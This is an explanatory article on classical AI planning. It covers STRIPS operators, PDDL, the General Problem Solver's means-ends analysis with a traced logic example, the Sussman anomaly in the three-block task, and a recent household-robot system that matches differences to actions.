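# How planning agents choose actions to close the gap between current state and goal

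## States, goals, differences and actions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that work out, before acting, a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a desired one. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described an early planner they were writing at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. By the early 2000s, researchers were working on planners for spacecraft control, planetary rovers, logistics and manufacturing, according to *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003). These programs differ a great deal internally, but most share a small vocabulary, much of which goes back to STRIPS.

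### The three-block task

A small example can introduce the terms. Three blocks, A, B and C, are within reach of a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The hand has to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

A *state* is a description of everything relevant that is true at one moment. Here it is a set of short facts, and the initial state has six of them:

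on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty

A block is clear when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. Any fact missing from the list counts as false. Ewing and Greenwald (2026) call this the closed-world assumption in *Planning with PDDL*, a set of course notes from Brown University. The list therefore doesn't need to include negative facts, such as that B is not on C or that A is not on B.

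The *goal* is the set of conditions that must hold at the end, here on(A, B) and on(B, C). Unlike a state, a goal is usually a partial description. With three blocks, only one arrangement satisfies this goal, but a fourth block, D, could end up on the table, on top of A, underneath C or in the hand.

A *difference* is a way in which the current state does not match the goal or an action's preconditions. The initial state has two differences from the goal: A is not on B, and B is not on C.

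An *operator* is an action template, and filling in its objects turns it into an *action*. An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the hand can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. The table lists the four operators as given in Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world*, a standard description of the domain.

| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
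| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

For example, unstack(C, A) is applicable because its three preconditions are all among the six initial facts. Applying it deletes on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty, and adds holding(C) and clear(A). The other three facts stay the same in the next state.

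That last step was a real problem at the time. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as theorem proving, and the programmer had to write special axioms for the relations that an action leaves unchanged. After every robot movement, the program might have to prove again that a box had not moved. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an operator changes and assumed that everything else persists. This convention saves work, but leaving out an effect can make a planner accept impossible actions. For example, the pick-up operator in Ewing and Greenwald's notes lacks the effect that makes clear(x) false. After block B is picked up, holding(B) and clear(B) are both true, so the preconditions of stack(B, B) hold and a planner using those operators could put B on top of itself.

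### A planning task as mathematics

Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives the standard definition, which amounts to a tuple of five parts:

$$(S, A, \gamma, s_0, S_g)$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $S_g$ the set of states in which the goal holds. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. For operators like the ones above,

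$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s,$$

and it is undefined otherwise. Here pre, add and del stand for the action's preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions $a_1; \dots; a_n$ that takes $s_0$ to some state in $S_g$ when $\gamma$ applies them in order, and its length is $n$.

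The definition relies on strong assumptions. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes the environment in *classical* planning as discrete, deterministic and fully observable. This means that the world changes in separate steps, each action has exactly one outcome, and the agent can see every relevant fact.

A table of $\gamma$ would also work, but operators are better mainly because the four of them stay the same length as blocks are added, while the table grows rapidly. The three-block task has 22 reachable states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it, which is few enough to draw on a sheet of paper. With ten blocks, there are about 59 million arrangements with the hand empty alone, although no shortest plan needs more than 40 actions.

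The shortest plan for the three-block task has six actions:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

No shorter plan exists. A and B both have to leave the table, and C has to come off A before the hand can lift A. So each of the three blocks moves at least once, and each move takes two actions.

### Why a thermostat is not a planner

A thermostat also closes the gap between current state and goal. Set to 20 degrees, it might switch the heater on when the reading drops below 19.5 and off when it passes 20.5. This rule maps the present error directly to a response. The device does not predict future temperatures, and does not need to, because heating a cold room always moves the reading in the right direction.

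The robot hand can't be run the same way, by counting the unmet goal conditions and taking whichever action lowers the count, because no action lowers it in the initial state. The only two applicable actions, unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B), both leave the count at two. Along the six-action plan the count runs 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, so the first three actions don't lower it.

Suppose instead that A is already on B, with C beside them on the table. One goal condition holds and one does not, so the count is one. But the hand cannot lift B while A is on top of it, so any plan has to take A off, which raises the count to two. A controller that accepted only improvements would never remove A. A planner can, because it applies $\gamma$ repeatedly to its internal description and finds that five further actions complete the tower. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished applying an operator, which changes the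 program's model of the world, from executing the routine behind that operator, which moves the robot.

The comparison does not go all the planner's way. If someone opens a window, the thermostat copes without any description of windows. If someone knocks B off the tower, a plan worked out beforehand is simply wrong from that point on, unless something compares the observed state with the expected one. (Engineers also build controllers that predict, so the contrast is between two ways of choosing an action, and plenty of real machines use both.)

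### Valid plans and shortest plans

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns solves the task, and *complete* if it returns a plan whenever one exists. A planner can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that always gives up is sound because it never returns a wrong plan, but it is not complete because it also fails on tasks that have a solution.

Search strategies differ in how much memory they need and whether they are guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* compares several ways of searching forward from the initial state. Breadth-first search tries every one-action sequence, then every two-action sequence, and so on. It is sound and complete, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Depth-first search follows one sequence as far as it goes and needs far less memory, but it may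 never finish because it can keep picking up and putting down the same object. Since a classical task has finitely many states, checking for repeated states ensures that the search finishes.

Breadth-first search also finds a shortest plan first, if every action counts the same. But even with three blocks, it has to generate most of the reachable states. Of the 22 reachable states, 18 are fewer than six actions from the start, and the search generates all 18 before it reaches the finished tower.

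Finding a plan that works is often much easier than finding a shortest one. In block-stacking problems, an agent can first put on the table every block that has to move, then build the towers from the bottom up. This always works and moves no block more than twice. Any plan has to move each of those blocks at least once, so this one is at most twice the minimum length.

In the three-block task, the recipe happens to produce the six-action plan. If the blocks instead start as a tower with C on B and B on A, and the goal stays the same, the recipe takes eight actions because it puts B on the table and then picks it up again. UMBC's course slides *13.2 pddl* show planner output that solves this version in six actions by moving B directly from A onto C.

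Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, showed that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the number of blocks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They traced the difficulty to choosing the action that best helps with several goals at once. The problem becomes easy if plans can be slightly longer than necessary. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, handled ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans that averaged well under twice the shortest length.

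Many planners guarantee only that a chosen action lies on some plan that reaches the goal, so saying that a planner chose an action because it lies on the best plan is a strong claim.

### PDDL

Researchers write planning tasks in a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL. A committee under Drew McDermott created it for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could attempt identical problems, and Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out the original version. A task comes in two parts. The *domain* contains whatever stays the same from one problem to the next: the kinds of fact that can hold (predicates), the operators, optionally the types of object, and a list of the language features that a planner must support. The *problem* names the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the three blocks it is short:

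```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
         (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

In a later version of PDDL, Fox and Long introduced actions with durations, a settled syntax for numerical quantities such as fuel, and a way to specify what a good plan should minimise. The competition's list, ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, records further additions up to version 3.1, including preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty. However, most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it, according to ANU's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, but that is enough for the block operators.

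Ghallab and colleagues wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and no "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. In their example, moving a briefcase brings its contents to the new place and removes them from the old one, but a programmer might want the planner to consider the action only for bringing things somewhere, never for removing them. Standard PDDL excludes such advice, so two planners given the same files can choose different actions because of differences in the planners themselves.

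### Three questions for an auditor

Anyone who has the operators, the initial state and the goal can check whether a plan works by applying its actions one at a time, without knowing how the planner produced it. Programs called validators automate this check. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a validation tool to score language models and conventional planners on the same 360 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. These results are good evidence that the systems can produce working plans, but they don't show how the model arrived at its plans. A plan can also pass validation and still be wrong if the operators are wrong, as the self-stacking block shows.

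The obvious explanation for why the planner chose unstack(C, A) is that the fifth action, pick-up(A), requires clear(A), and A is not clear while C is on it. Anyone can work this out from the plan and the operators. It explains the action's role in the plan, which is often what a user wants to know.

A program's stated reason for an action may not be why it chose that action. Suppose a program prints "I moved C in order to free A." A planner that uses means-ends analysis chooses operators because they reduce a detected difference, so it may well have had clear(A) as an explicit subgoal when it selected the move. If so, the sentence is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the choice. A breadth-first planner tries both applicable actions, continues layer by layer, and returns the first sequence that reaches the goal. It would return the same six actions without ever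 representing what moving C was for. If it printed the same sentence, the sentence would correctly describe what the move does in the plan but not why the planner chose it.

To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs a *trace*, which is a record of the steps the planner took to reach its plan, or some other access to the process. Conventional planners can supply a trace because they follow a well-defined decision procedure. A language model's decision process is often opaque, as *TESS* (2026) notes, so the auditor may get only a fluent and sensible reason for moving C.

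## How the General Problem Solver picked an action for each difference

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the best-known early program to use means-ends analysis. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing it in 1957 and presented it two years later at a Unesco conference in Paris, in a paper published in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959). They wanted the program to solve problems the way college students did. To learn how students did this, they had recorded them thinking aloud while working on symbolic logic exercises.

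The introductory example for the General Problem Solver is a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't run without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that he needs one. This new difference is one of communication, which a telephone can remove.

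The method assumes that comparing the current state with the goal reveals differences between them. It also assumes that each operator changes some features and leaves others alone, so that a program can match operators to differences. Finally, it assumes that some differences are harder to remove than others, which makes it worth removing a hard one even if this creates an easier one.

### Three kinds of goal

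GPS works on "objects", which can be logical expressions, chess positions or arrangements of blocks, and which correspond to states in later planners. It has three kinds of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform** object a into object b. Compare the two. If they match, stop. Otherwise take the most important difference and set up a goal to reduce it. If that produces a new object c, set up the goal of transforming c into b.
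- **Reduce** a difference between a and b. Look up an operator that affects this kind of difference and set up a goal to apply it. If that fails, look up another.
- **Apply** an operator to a. Compare a with the form that the operator requires. If a fits, produce the result. If it doesn't, treat the misfit as a new difference and try to remove it first.

The methods call one another, so one goal produces a tree of subgoals. Before working on any goal, GPS tests whether the goal is worth achieving and looks achievable, and drops it if not.

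The three-block task can be worked through by hand this way. If the first difference is that A is not on B, the operator stack(A, B) would remove it, but the hand must be holding A. The operator pick-up(A) would achieve that, but it requires A to be clear. Three operators can make A clear: unstack(C, A), put-down(A), and stack(A, y) for some block y. The last two require the hand to be holding A, which is the condition pick-up(A) was meant to achieve, so using them would be circular. The preconditions of unstack(C, A) all hold, so the procedure chooses it as the first action in order to free A.

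But the first action also depends on which difference the program takes up first. If it starts with "B is not on C", the same procedure picks up B, since B is already clear. (Either order causes problems later because the two goal conditions interfere with each other.) Fully explaining an action therefore requires both the difference it removed and the order in which the program took up the differences.

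### The table of connections

GPS's main test bed was twelve rules for rewriting logical expressions. In modern notation, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "implies". A double-headed arrow marks a rule that works in both directions. Two negations in a row cancel.

| Rule | What it permits |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A ∨ B ⇔ B ∨ A; A ∧ B ⇔ B ∧ A |
| 2 | A → B ⇔ ¬B → ¬A |
| 3 | A ∨ A ⇔ A; A ∧ A ⇔ A |
| 4 | A ∨ (B ∨ C) ⇔ (A ∨ B) ∨ C; likewise for ∧ |
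| 5 | A ∨ B ⇔ ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B) |
| 6 | A → B ⇔ ¬A ∨ B |
| 7 | A ∨ (B ∧ C) ⇔ (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C); likewise with ∧ and ∨ exchanged |
| 8 | A ∧ B ⇒ A; A ∧ B ⇒ B |
| 9 | A ⇒ A ∨ X, for any expression X |
| 10 | A and B, as two separate lines ⇒ A ∧ B |
| 11 | A → B and A ⇒ B |
| 12 | A → B and B → C ⇒ A → C |

To get from a difference to a rule, GPS uses a *table of connections*, which lists the rules that affect each kind of difference. With seven kinds of difference, comparing the two sides of every rule gives this table:

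| Difference to remove | Rules to try |
| --- | --- |
| A term is missing | 3, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| There is a term too many | 3, 7, 8, 11, 12 |
| The connective is wrong | 5, 6, 7 |
| The whole expression has the wrong sign | 5 |
| A part has the wrong sign | 2, 5, 6 |
| The grouping is wrong | 4, 7 |
| The parts are in the wrong position | 1, 2 |

The table narrows the choice of rules. If two parts are in the wrong order, for example, it leaves only two of the twelve rules to consider. It doesn't guarantee that either will help, and it doesn't show what to do after applying one.

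Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS its table, but they noted in Computers and Automation that a program could easily work out the entries itself. For example, rule 1 reverses the order of A and B, so it belongs in the row for position. The block operators are even easier to index because their "makes true" column already lists the differences each one can remove.

The same paper ranks the differences, using a slightly different list. From most to least important, they are a letter that is missing altogether, a letter that should not be there, too few occurrences of a letter, too many occurrences, a wrong sign, a wrong connective, wrong grouping and wrong position. Any difference between whole expressions outranks any difference between their parts. GPS takes the highest-ranked difference first. It also uses the ranking to drop any attempt in which removing an easy difference would require removing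 a harder one along the way.

Turning R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R shows both uses. The two halves of the whole expression are in the wrong order, so GPS applies rule 1 and gets (¬P → Q) ∧ R. The left half still has an arrow where it needs ∨. Rule 5 changes connectives, but it doesn't apply to expressions with an arrow. Preparing the expression for rule 5 would mean changing the connective, which is no easier than the change rule 5 was meant to make, so GPS rejects rule 5. Rule 6 applies directly and gives (P ∨ Q) ∧ R. Applying rule 1 again, inside the left half, finishes the problem.

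Trying every rule listed for a difference would still waste effort, so GPS first runs a quick feasibility test, which Newell and Simon described in their 1961 paper *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*. For logic, the test checks whether the expression's main connective matches the rule's and whether the rule needs more structure than the expression has. It also screens out rules that apply to any expression, such as the one that turns any A into A ∧ A, because they rarely help. Finally, it checks side conditions. For instance, Rule 8 works only on a whole expression, because dropping half of an "and" inside a larger expression can turn a true statement into a false one.

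### A trace with nineteen goals

The 1961 paper prints a trace of GPS on a harder problem. GPS starts from L1, which is (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q), and has to reach L0, which is ¬(¬Q ∧ P). Paraphrased, the trace goes as follows:

| Goal | Request | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transform L1 into L0 | L1 contains R and L0 does not |
| 2 | Delete R from L1 | Rule 8 may do it |
| 3 | Apply rule 8 to L1 | Gives L2: R → ¬P |
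| 4 | Transform L2 into L0 | L2 has no Q |
| 5 | Add Q to L2 | Rejected |
| 6 | Apply rule 8 to L1, keeping the other half | Gives L3: ¬R → Q |
| 7 | Transform L3 into L0 | L3 has no P |
| 8 | Add P to L3 | Rejected |
| 9 | Apply rule 7 to L1 | The left half needs ∨ |
| 10 | Change the left connective of L1 to ∨ | Rule 6 may do it |
| 11 | Apply rule 6 to the left half of L1 | Gives L4: (¬R ∨ ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) |
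| 12 | Apply rule 7 to L4 | The right half needs ∨ |
| 13 | Change the right connective of L4 to ∨ | Rule 6 may do it |
| 14 | Apply rule 6 to the right half of L4 | Gives L5: (¬R ∨ ¬P) ∧ (R ∨ Q) |
| 15 | Apply rule 7 to L5 | One half has ¬R, the other R |
| 16 | Change the sign of R in the right half of L5 | Rule 6 may do it |
| 17 | Apply rule 6 to the right half of L5 | Gives L6: (¬R ∨ ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) |
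| 18 | Apply rule 7 to L6 | The right half needs ∨ |
| 19 | Change the right connective of L6 to ∨ | Rejected |

GPS tries rule 8 first because L1 contains an R that the target lacks, and rule 8 deletes terms. The rule can keep either half of L1, but both halves still contain R, and each lacks a letter that the target needs. Adding a missing letter ranks as harder than deleting a surplus one, so both results leave GPS with a harder problem, and it gives up on rule 8 after trying them.

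GPS next tries rule 7, which can merge two occurrences of a letter into one by turning (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B ∧ C). L1 has the "and" in the middle that rule 7 requires, but it has arrows inside both halves where the rule requires ∨. GPS therefore uses rule 6 to prepare the expression for rule 7, not because the difference between L1 and L0 calls for rule 6 at this point. In the same way, someone might pick up a telephone only because their car needs a battery.

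Applying rule 6 to the right half turns ¬R into R, but rule 7 requires the same letter with the same sign in both halves. To correct the sign, GPS applies rule 6 to the right half again, which undoes the previous step and produces L6, an expression identical to L4. GPS stores L6 under a new label without comparing it with the earlier expressions, then sets up goals 18 and 19, which repeat goals 12 and 13. It rejects goal 19, finds no untried options for the goals above it, and abandons this approach.

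Checking for repeated expressions would have caught this. Later versions of the program had the means to do so. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a test for identical goals and lists a routine for comparing expressions.

Giving up on rule 8 was the more serious mistake. The problem has a six-step solution that begins by using rule 8 twice to put R → ¬P and ¬R → Q on separate lines. Rule 2 turns the second of these into ¬Q → R, and rule 12 chains it with the first to give ¬Q → ¬P, which eliminates R. Rule 6 makes this Q ∨ ¬P, and rule 5 makes it ¬(¬Q ∧ P). Each half lacks one of the goal's letters, as GPS found, but together they contain both P and Q. GPS rejected the first step of a correct proof because it evaluated each half separately.

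An auditor would want a trace like this one because it gives the actual reason for every step, including the bad ones. For example, GPS applied rule 6 at goal 11 because of goal 10, which it had set up because of goal 9. A reader can also see the ranking that led GPS to reject rule 8, and can disagree with that ranking.

### Comparing the trace with a student

GPS's trace reliably records what GPS did. To test whether it also describes what a person does, Newell and Simon compared it line by line with the spoken protocol of a student working on the same problem. The student did not need to know any logic. He talked throughout, telling the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote down the result.

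The student's steps match GPS's surprisingly closely. He first thought of rule 8 but dropped it because he would lose either the P or the Q. He then looked for a way to remove the arrows, settled on rule 6, and said he hoped to use rule 7 afterwards. He reached L5 and saw that one R had the wrong sign. He went back to the expression labeled L4 in GPS's solution, tried rule 7, and found that the remaining arrow was in the way. He got stuck at about the point where GPS ran out of options.

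They also differ in several ways:

- The student ruled out both halves of rule 8 in one remark, while GPS tried them one after the other.
- He applied rule 6 to both sides at once. GPS did the left side, tried rule 7, and only then did the right side.
- He mentioned rule 6 before rule 7, whereas GPS chose rule 7 first and brought in rule 6 to make it possible.
- He returned to L4 on purpose, remarking that he should have changed only the left side. GPS produced the same expression by accident, and its trace has nothing like his second thoughts.
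- Some of his steps took place only in his head, and others went up on the board. GPS treats every expression it produces alike.

The fourth difference seems the most serious because different processes produced the same sequence of expressions in the two records. Anyone who compared only the expressions would count this as a match.

Newell and Simon were cautious about what the comparison could show. It covered one subject on part of one problem, and a program has so many degrees of freedom that its designers can adjust it until it fits. They had also built GPS with protocols of this kind in mind.

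VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, reports that later models in the General Problem Solver's tradition accounted for people's moves on puzzles, their comments, the pauses between moves and their eye movements. But the puzzles needed almost no background knowledge, and the early models assumed that people learned little or nothing while solving them. VanLehn knew of no comparable model for experts in fields such as physics or medical diagnosis.

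Later work did not solve the problem of relying on a single subject. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes the full procedure that grew out of this work. A researcher infers from the protocol how the subject represents the problem, translates each remark into a step, and looks for rules that would pick the same steps. The researcher then runs those rules as a program to see whether it behaves like the subject. Ohlsson, who used the method himself, argues that researchers abandoned it because it had no systematic way of combining results from many people, and because the search for general strategies that everyone uses had failed. He still regards the broader idea, that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching through possible steps using rules of thumb, as the centrepiece of the field. So there is decent evidence that people do something like means-ends analysis,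 but little that any given person follows GPS's procedure in detail.

### What a person had to supply for each task

GPS is called "general" because the core of the program contains the goals, the methods and the procedures for working through them, but nothing about logic or any other subject. Everything specific to a subject goes into a separate part that Newell calls the task environment.

According to Newell's guide, the core of GPS-2-2 took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment about 2,100. To add a new subject, a programmer has to write, among other things, the operators, a routine that compares two objects and reports their differences, the ordering of those differences, the table of connections, and filters that screen out unsuitable operators. A person therefore decides what counts as a difference, which differences matter most and what to do about each,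 while GPS does the bookkeeping and the search.

GPS-2-2 had one other complete environment, for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which took up about 900 words. In the usual version, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. The logic rules are patterns with an input form and an output form, but boat trips don't fit that format well, so Newell's guide has a special routine for carrying them out, along with a test of whether a position is allowed.

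The puzzle is awkward for a program that tries to reduce differences, because five of the eleven crossings in the shortest solution bring people back. The number of people still on the starting bank runs 6, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0. Means-ends analysis can justify most of the return trips, since nobody can cross unless the boat is on their side, and someone has to row it there. The sixth crossing is harder to justify because it brings back two people, a missionary and a cannibal. If either rowed back alone, missionaries would be outnumbered on one of the banks. A program that looked only at the number of people left to move would avoid this crossing, although every solution requires it.

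The main study of how widely the approach could be applied was George Ernst and Newell's 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They extended the program and gave it eleven kinds of task, including missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, measuring out water with jugs, parsing sentences and completing series of letters. Another was the puzzle of crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which has no solution.

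This was an impressive range for a single program in the 1960s. But the problems were small, and for each one a person had to describe the objects and operators and provide the differences and their order. A good choice of differences can make a problem much easier to solve, so it is hard to say how much of each success was due to GPS and how much to the person who prepared the task.

VanLehn's account of human problem solving separates *understanding* a problem, which yields an initial state, a set of operators and a test for success, from *searching* for the solution. He gave a nine-year-old girl, whom he calls Cathy, a puzzle about three men who weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds and have a boat that carries 200. Nobody told Cathy that the men could not swim, or which combinations of passengers were allowed. She worked both out before she began, and from then on she mentioned only legal boat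 trips. With GPS, the programmer did the work of understanding the problem. The program received the resulting initial state, operators and test for success, together with advice on which differences to tackle first.

GPS's designers wanted it to take over more of this work. *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (Newell and Simon, 1959), a RAND report from the same year as the Paris paper, discussed learning. Filling in the table is the easy part, as the example of rule 1 suggests. Choosing a useful set of differences and ranking them is harder, because no single rule contains that information. In GPS-2-2, a person still wrote both the table and the ordering.

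### Looking up actions for differences in a recent robot system

Robotics researchers still use the basic procedure. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) describes a system for household tasks in which the goal is a range of acceptable values. A person demonstrates a task once, for example by pouring milk into a bowl. The system compares the scene before and after, then asks which changes mattered and how much they may vary. In the paper's example, it took ten questions to establish that some container should end up holding between 0.28 and 0.32 litres of liquid.

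Given a new scene, the system computes which properties of which objects fall outside the goal. For each difference, it looks for an *Action*, an abstract change such as transferring contents, by going through the Actions' defined effects. It then looks for a *Skill*, a concrete way for the robot to make that change. This links differences to Actions as the table of connections did, except that the program fills in the table itself, much as the GPS paper suggested in 1959. When several plans would work, the system picks one with the fewest steps.

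In one test, a bowl held 0.2 litres, and a milk carton and two cups held 0.1 litres each. The goal was a container with either 0.42 to 0.45 or 0.48 to 0.52 litres. The system planned to empty the carton and the first cup into the bowl, then add 0.02 litres from the second cup, for a total of 0.42 litres. Planning took 0.034 seconds. A simulated robot arm then carried out the plan, although the simulation contained no liquid and represented the amount poured by the time spent pouring.

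The method still depends a good deal on a person. To change a liquid level, it sorts the other containers by how much they hold, then goes through them in turn. This is a custom procedure, and a person would have to write another for each further property. Costinescu and Burschka considered a general search over all possible Skills and settings but judged it too slow.

Unlike GPS, the system does not yet treat an unmet precondition as a new difference. If the milk carton is closed, for example, it cannot make opening the carton a subgoal. GPS did this in its method for applying an operator, and Costinescu and Burschka propose doing the same by making the procedure call itself on the preconditions of a Skill.

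The system also handles each difference independently, which fails when a goal involves several containers. In one test, the bowl held 0.35 litres, the carton 0.8 and the two cups 0.2 and 0.3. The goal asked for one container with 0.4 to 0.5 litres, another with 0.05 to 0.15 and a third with 0.2 to 0.25. The first cup already met the last condition. Pouring 0.1 litres from the second cup into the bowl and another 0.1 into the carton would have met the other two, but the system did not find a correct plan. Every pour changes two containers, so removing one difference can create another, and a table that lists actions for each difference separately cannot record these side effects.

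## Ordering subgoals so that one does not undo another

A planner whose operators list what they make false can foresee side effects like those of pouring, but it also has to use those lists when it chooses which subgoal to work on next. STRIPS, the planner from the Stanford Research Institute, has the lists but does not use them to choose its next subgoal. On the three-block task, it builds part of the tower, takes it apart and builds it again.

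### The goal list in STRIPS

Nilsson and Fikes modelled the search in STRIPS on GPS. In a later retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson traced this to Fikes's background, since he had come from Carnegie Mellon University in 1969 with several years of GPS-style work behind him. GPS needed a table of connections, but STRIPS finds the connections in the operators themselves. It keeps a list of goals with the main goal at the end, and works as follows:

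1. Check whether the first goal on the list holds in the current state.
2. If it doesn't, work out what is missing and find an operator that makes it true.
3. Put that operator's preconditions at the front of the list as a new goal, and return to step 1.
4. If the first goal does hold, and it consists of an operator's preconditions, apply the operator, drop the goal and return to step 1. If it is the main goal, stop.

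STRIPS adds and removes goals only at the front of its list, so the list is a stack, and the planner always works on the newest subgoal first. When several operators could help, STRIPS makes a copy of the list for each one and treats the copies as branches of a search tree.

For step 2, STRIPS took the unusual approach of describing the world in logical statements and using a theorem prover to check whether a goal followed from them. If the prover could not finish the proof, STRIPS treated the unfinished part as the difference between the current state and the goal. An operator was relevant if the facts it added let the proof continue.

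In Nilsson and Fikes' worked example, a robot has to push one box to a given place and get a second box out of the way. STRIPS plans to push the second box first but leaves that box's destination blank. The next subgoal requires the robot to stand beside the first box, so STRIPS fills the blank with that spot, which saves the robot an extra trip. STRIPS could therefore postpone deciding where something should go, but not which subgoal to finish first.

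According to Tate's *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975), STRIPS works on the goal conditions in the order given, on the assumption that the actions for the second can simply follow those for the first. It tries another order only if it finds no plan. Sussman, whose own planner worked similarly, called this the linear assumption.

### The three-block task in both orders

The run below uses a simplified textbook version of STRIPS. It puts single conditions on the stack, looks them up in the list of facts instead of calling a theorem prover, and rechecks the whole goal at the end. It empties the hand by putting the block on the table.

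Suppose the planner works on on(A, B) first. It works back from stack(A, B) to unstacking C, as GPS's method did. The hand is now full, so the planner puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. The first condition holds after four actions. The hand must hold B to achieve on(B, C), but A is on top of B, so the planner takes A off again. It then moves B onto C, rechecks the goal, finds on(A, B) false and stacks A a second time.

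Starting with on(B, C) looks better at first, because putting B on C takes only two actions. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the planner has to dismantle the tower to reach it. It then puts A on B while B is on the table, which leads to the same problem as the other order.

| Step | on(A, B) first | on(B, C) first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack C from A | pick up B |
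| 2 | put down C | stack B on C |
| 3 | pick up A | unstack B from C (undoes on(B, C)) |
| 4 | stack A on B | put down B |
| 5 | unstack A from B (undoes on(A, B)) | unstack C from A |
| 6 | put down A | put down C |
| 7 | pick up B | pick up A |
| 8 | stack B on C | stack A on B |
| 9 | pick up A | unstack A from B (undoes on(A, B)) |
| 10 | stack A on B | put down A |
| 11 | | pick up B |
| 12 | | stack B on C |
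| 13 | | pick up A |
| 14 | | stack A on B |

The plans have 10 and 14 actions, while the shortest possible plan has 6. Tate found the same pattern with larger operators, one that clears a block and one that moves it. His version of STRIPS uses five actions when three would be enough, and the opposite order gives an even longer plan.

This is the *Sussman anomaly*. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with the problem and Gerald Sussman with making it famous through his work on HACKER. That program, the subject of Sussman's thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), wrote procedures for solving problems and stored them in a library for reuse. According to *Exercise 10.8* in AIMA-exercises, planners of the early 1970s could not solve the problem. This is true of a planner that must finish one subgoal and then the other without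 retrying either, but STRIPS could repeat a subgoal, so it reached the goal by a detour.

A planner could remove the detour afterwards. The course notes *Blocks World* describe cancelling neighbouring actions that undo each other, such as stacking A on B and immediately unstacking it. This removes steps 3 to 6 from the first column and steps 1 to 4 and 7 to 10 from the second, leaving the same six-action plan in both.

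But repairing an undone subgoal works here only because every block move is reversible. Tate mentions swapping the values of two computer registers. If the planner copies the second value into the first register, it overwrites a value it still needs, and no later action can bring that value back. The usual solution first copies one value to a spare location, a step that neither goal condition requires. Tate also names a puzzle involving keys and boxes in which such interactions would stop a STRIPS-like planner from finding any solution.

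### Interleaving the subgoals

From the initial state, four actions achieve on(A, B) and two achieve on(B, C). There are 15 ways to merge these two plans while keeping each plan's actions in order. The only merge that works is also the shortest plan for achieving both subgoals. In it, the hand puts C down, moves B onto C, and then picks up A. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next considers only two of the merges, one for each order of the subgoals, and both fail.

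HACKER partly addressed this problem. It recorded which conditions it had achieved and detected any action that would undo one, which Tate says STRIPS didn't do. When it found a violation, it reversed the order of the goals. In the three-block task, the reversed order caused another violation, which HACKER then allowed, producing the same plan as STRIPS.

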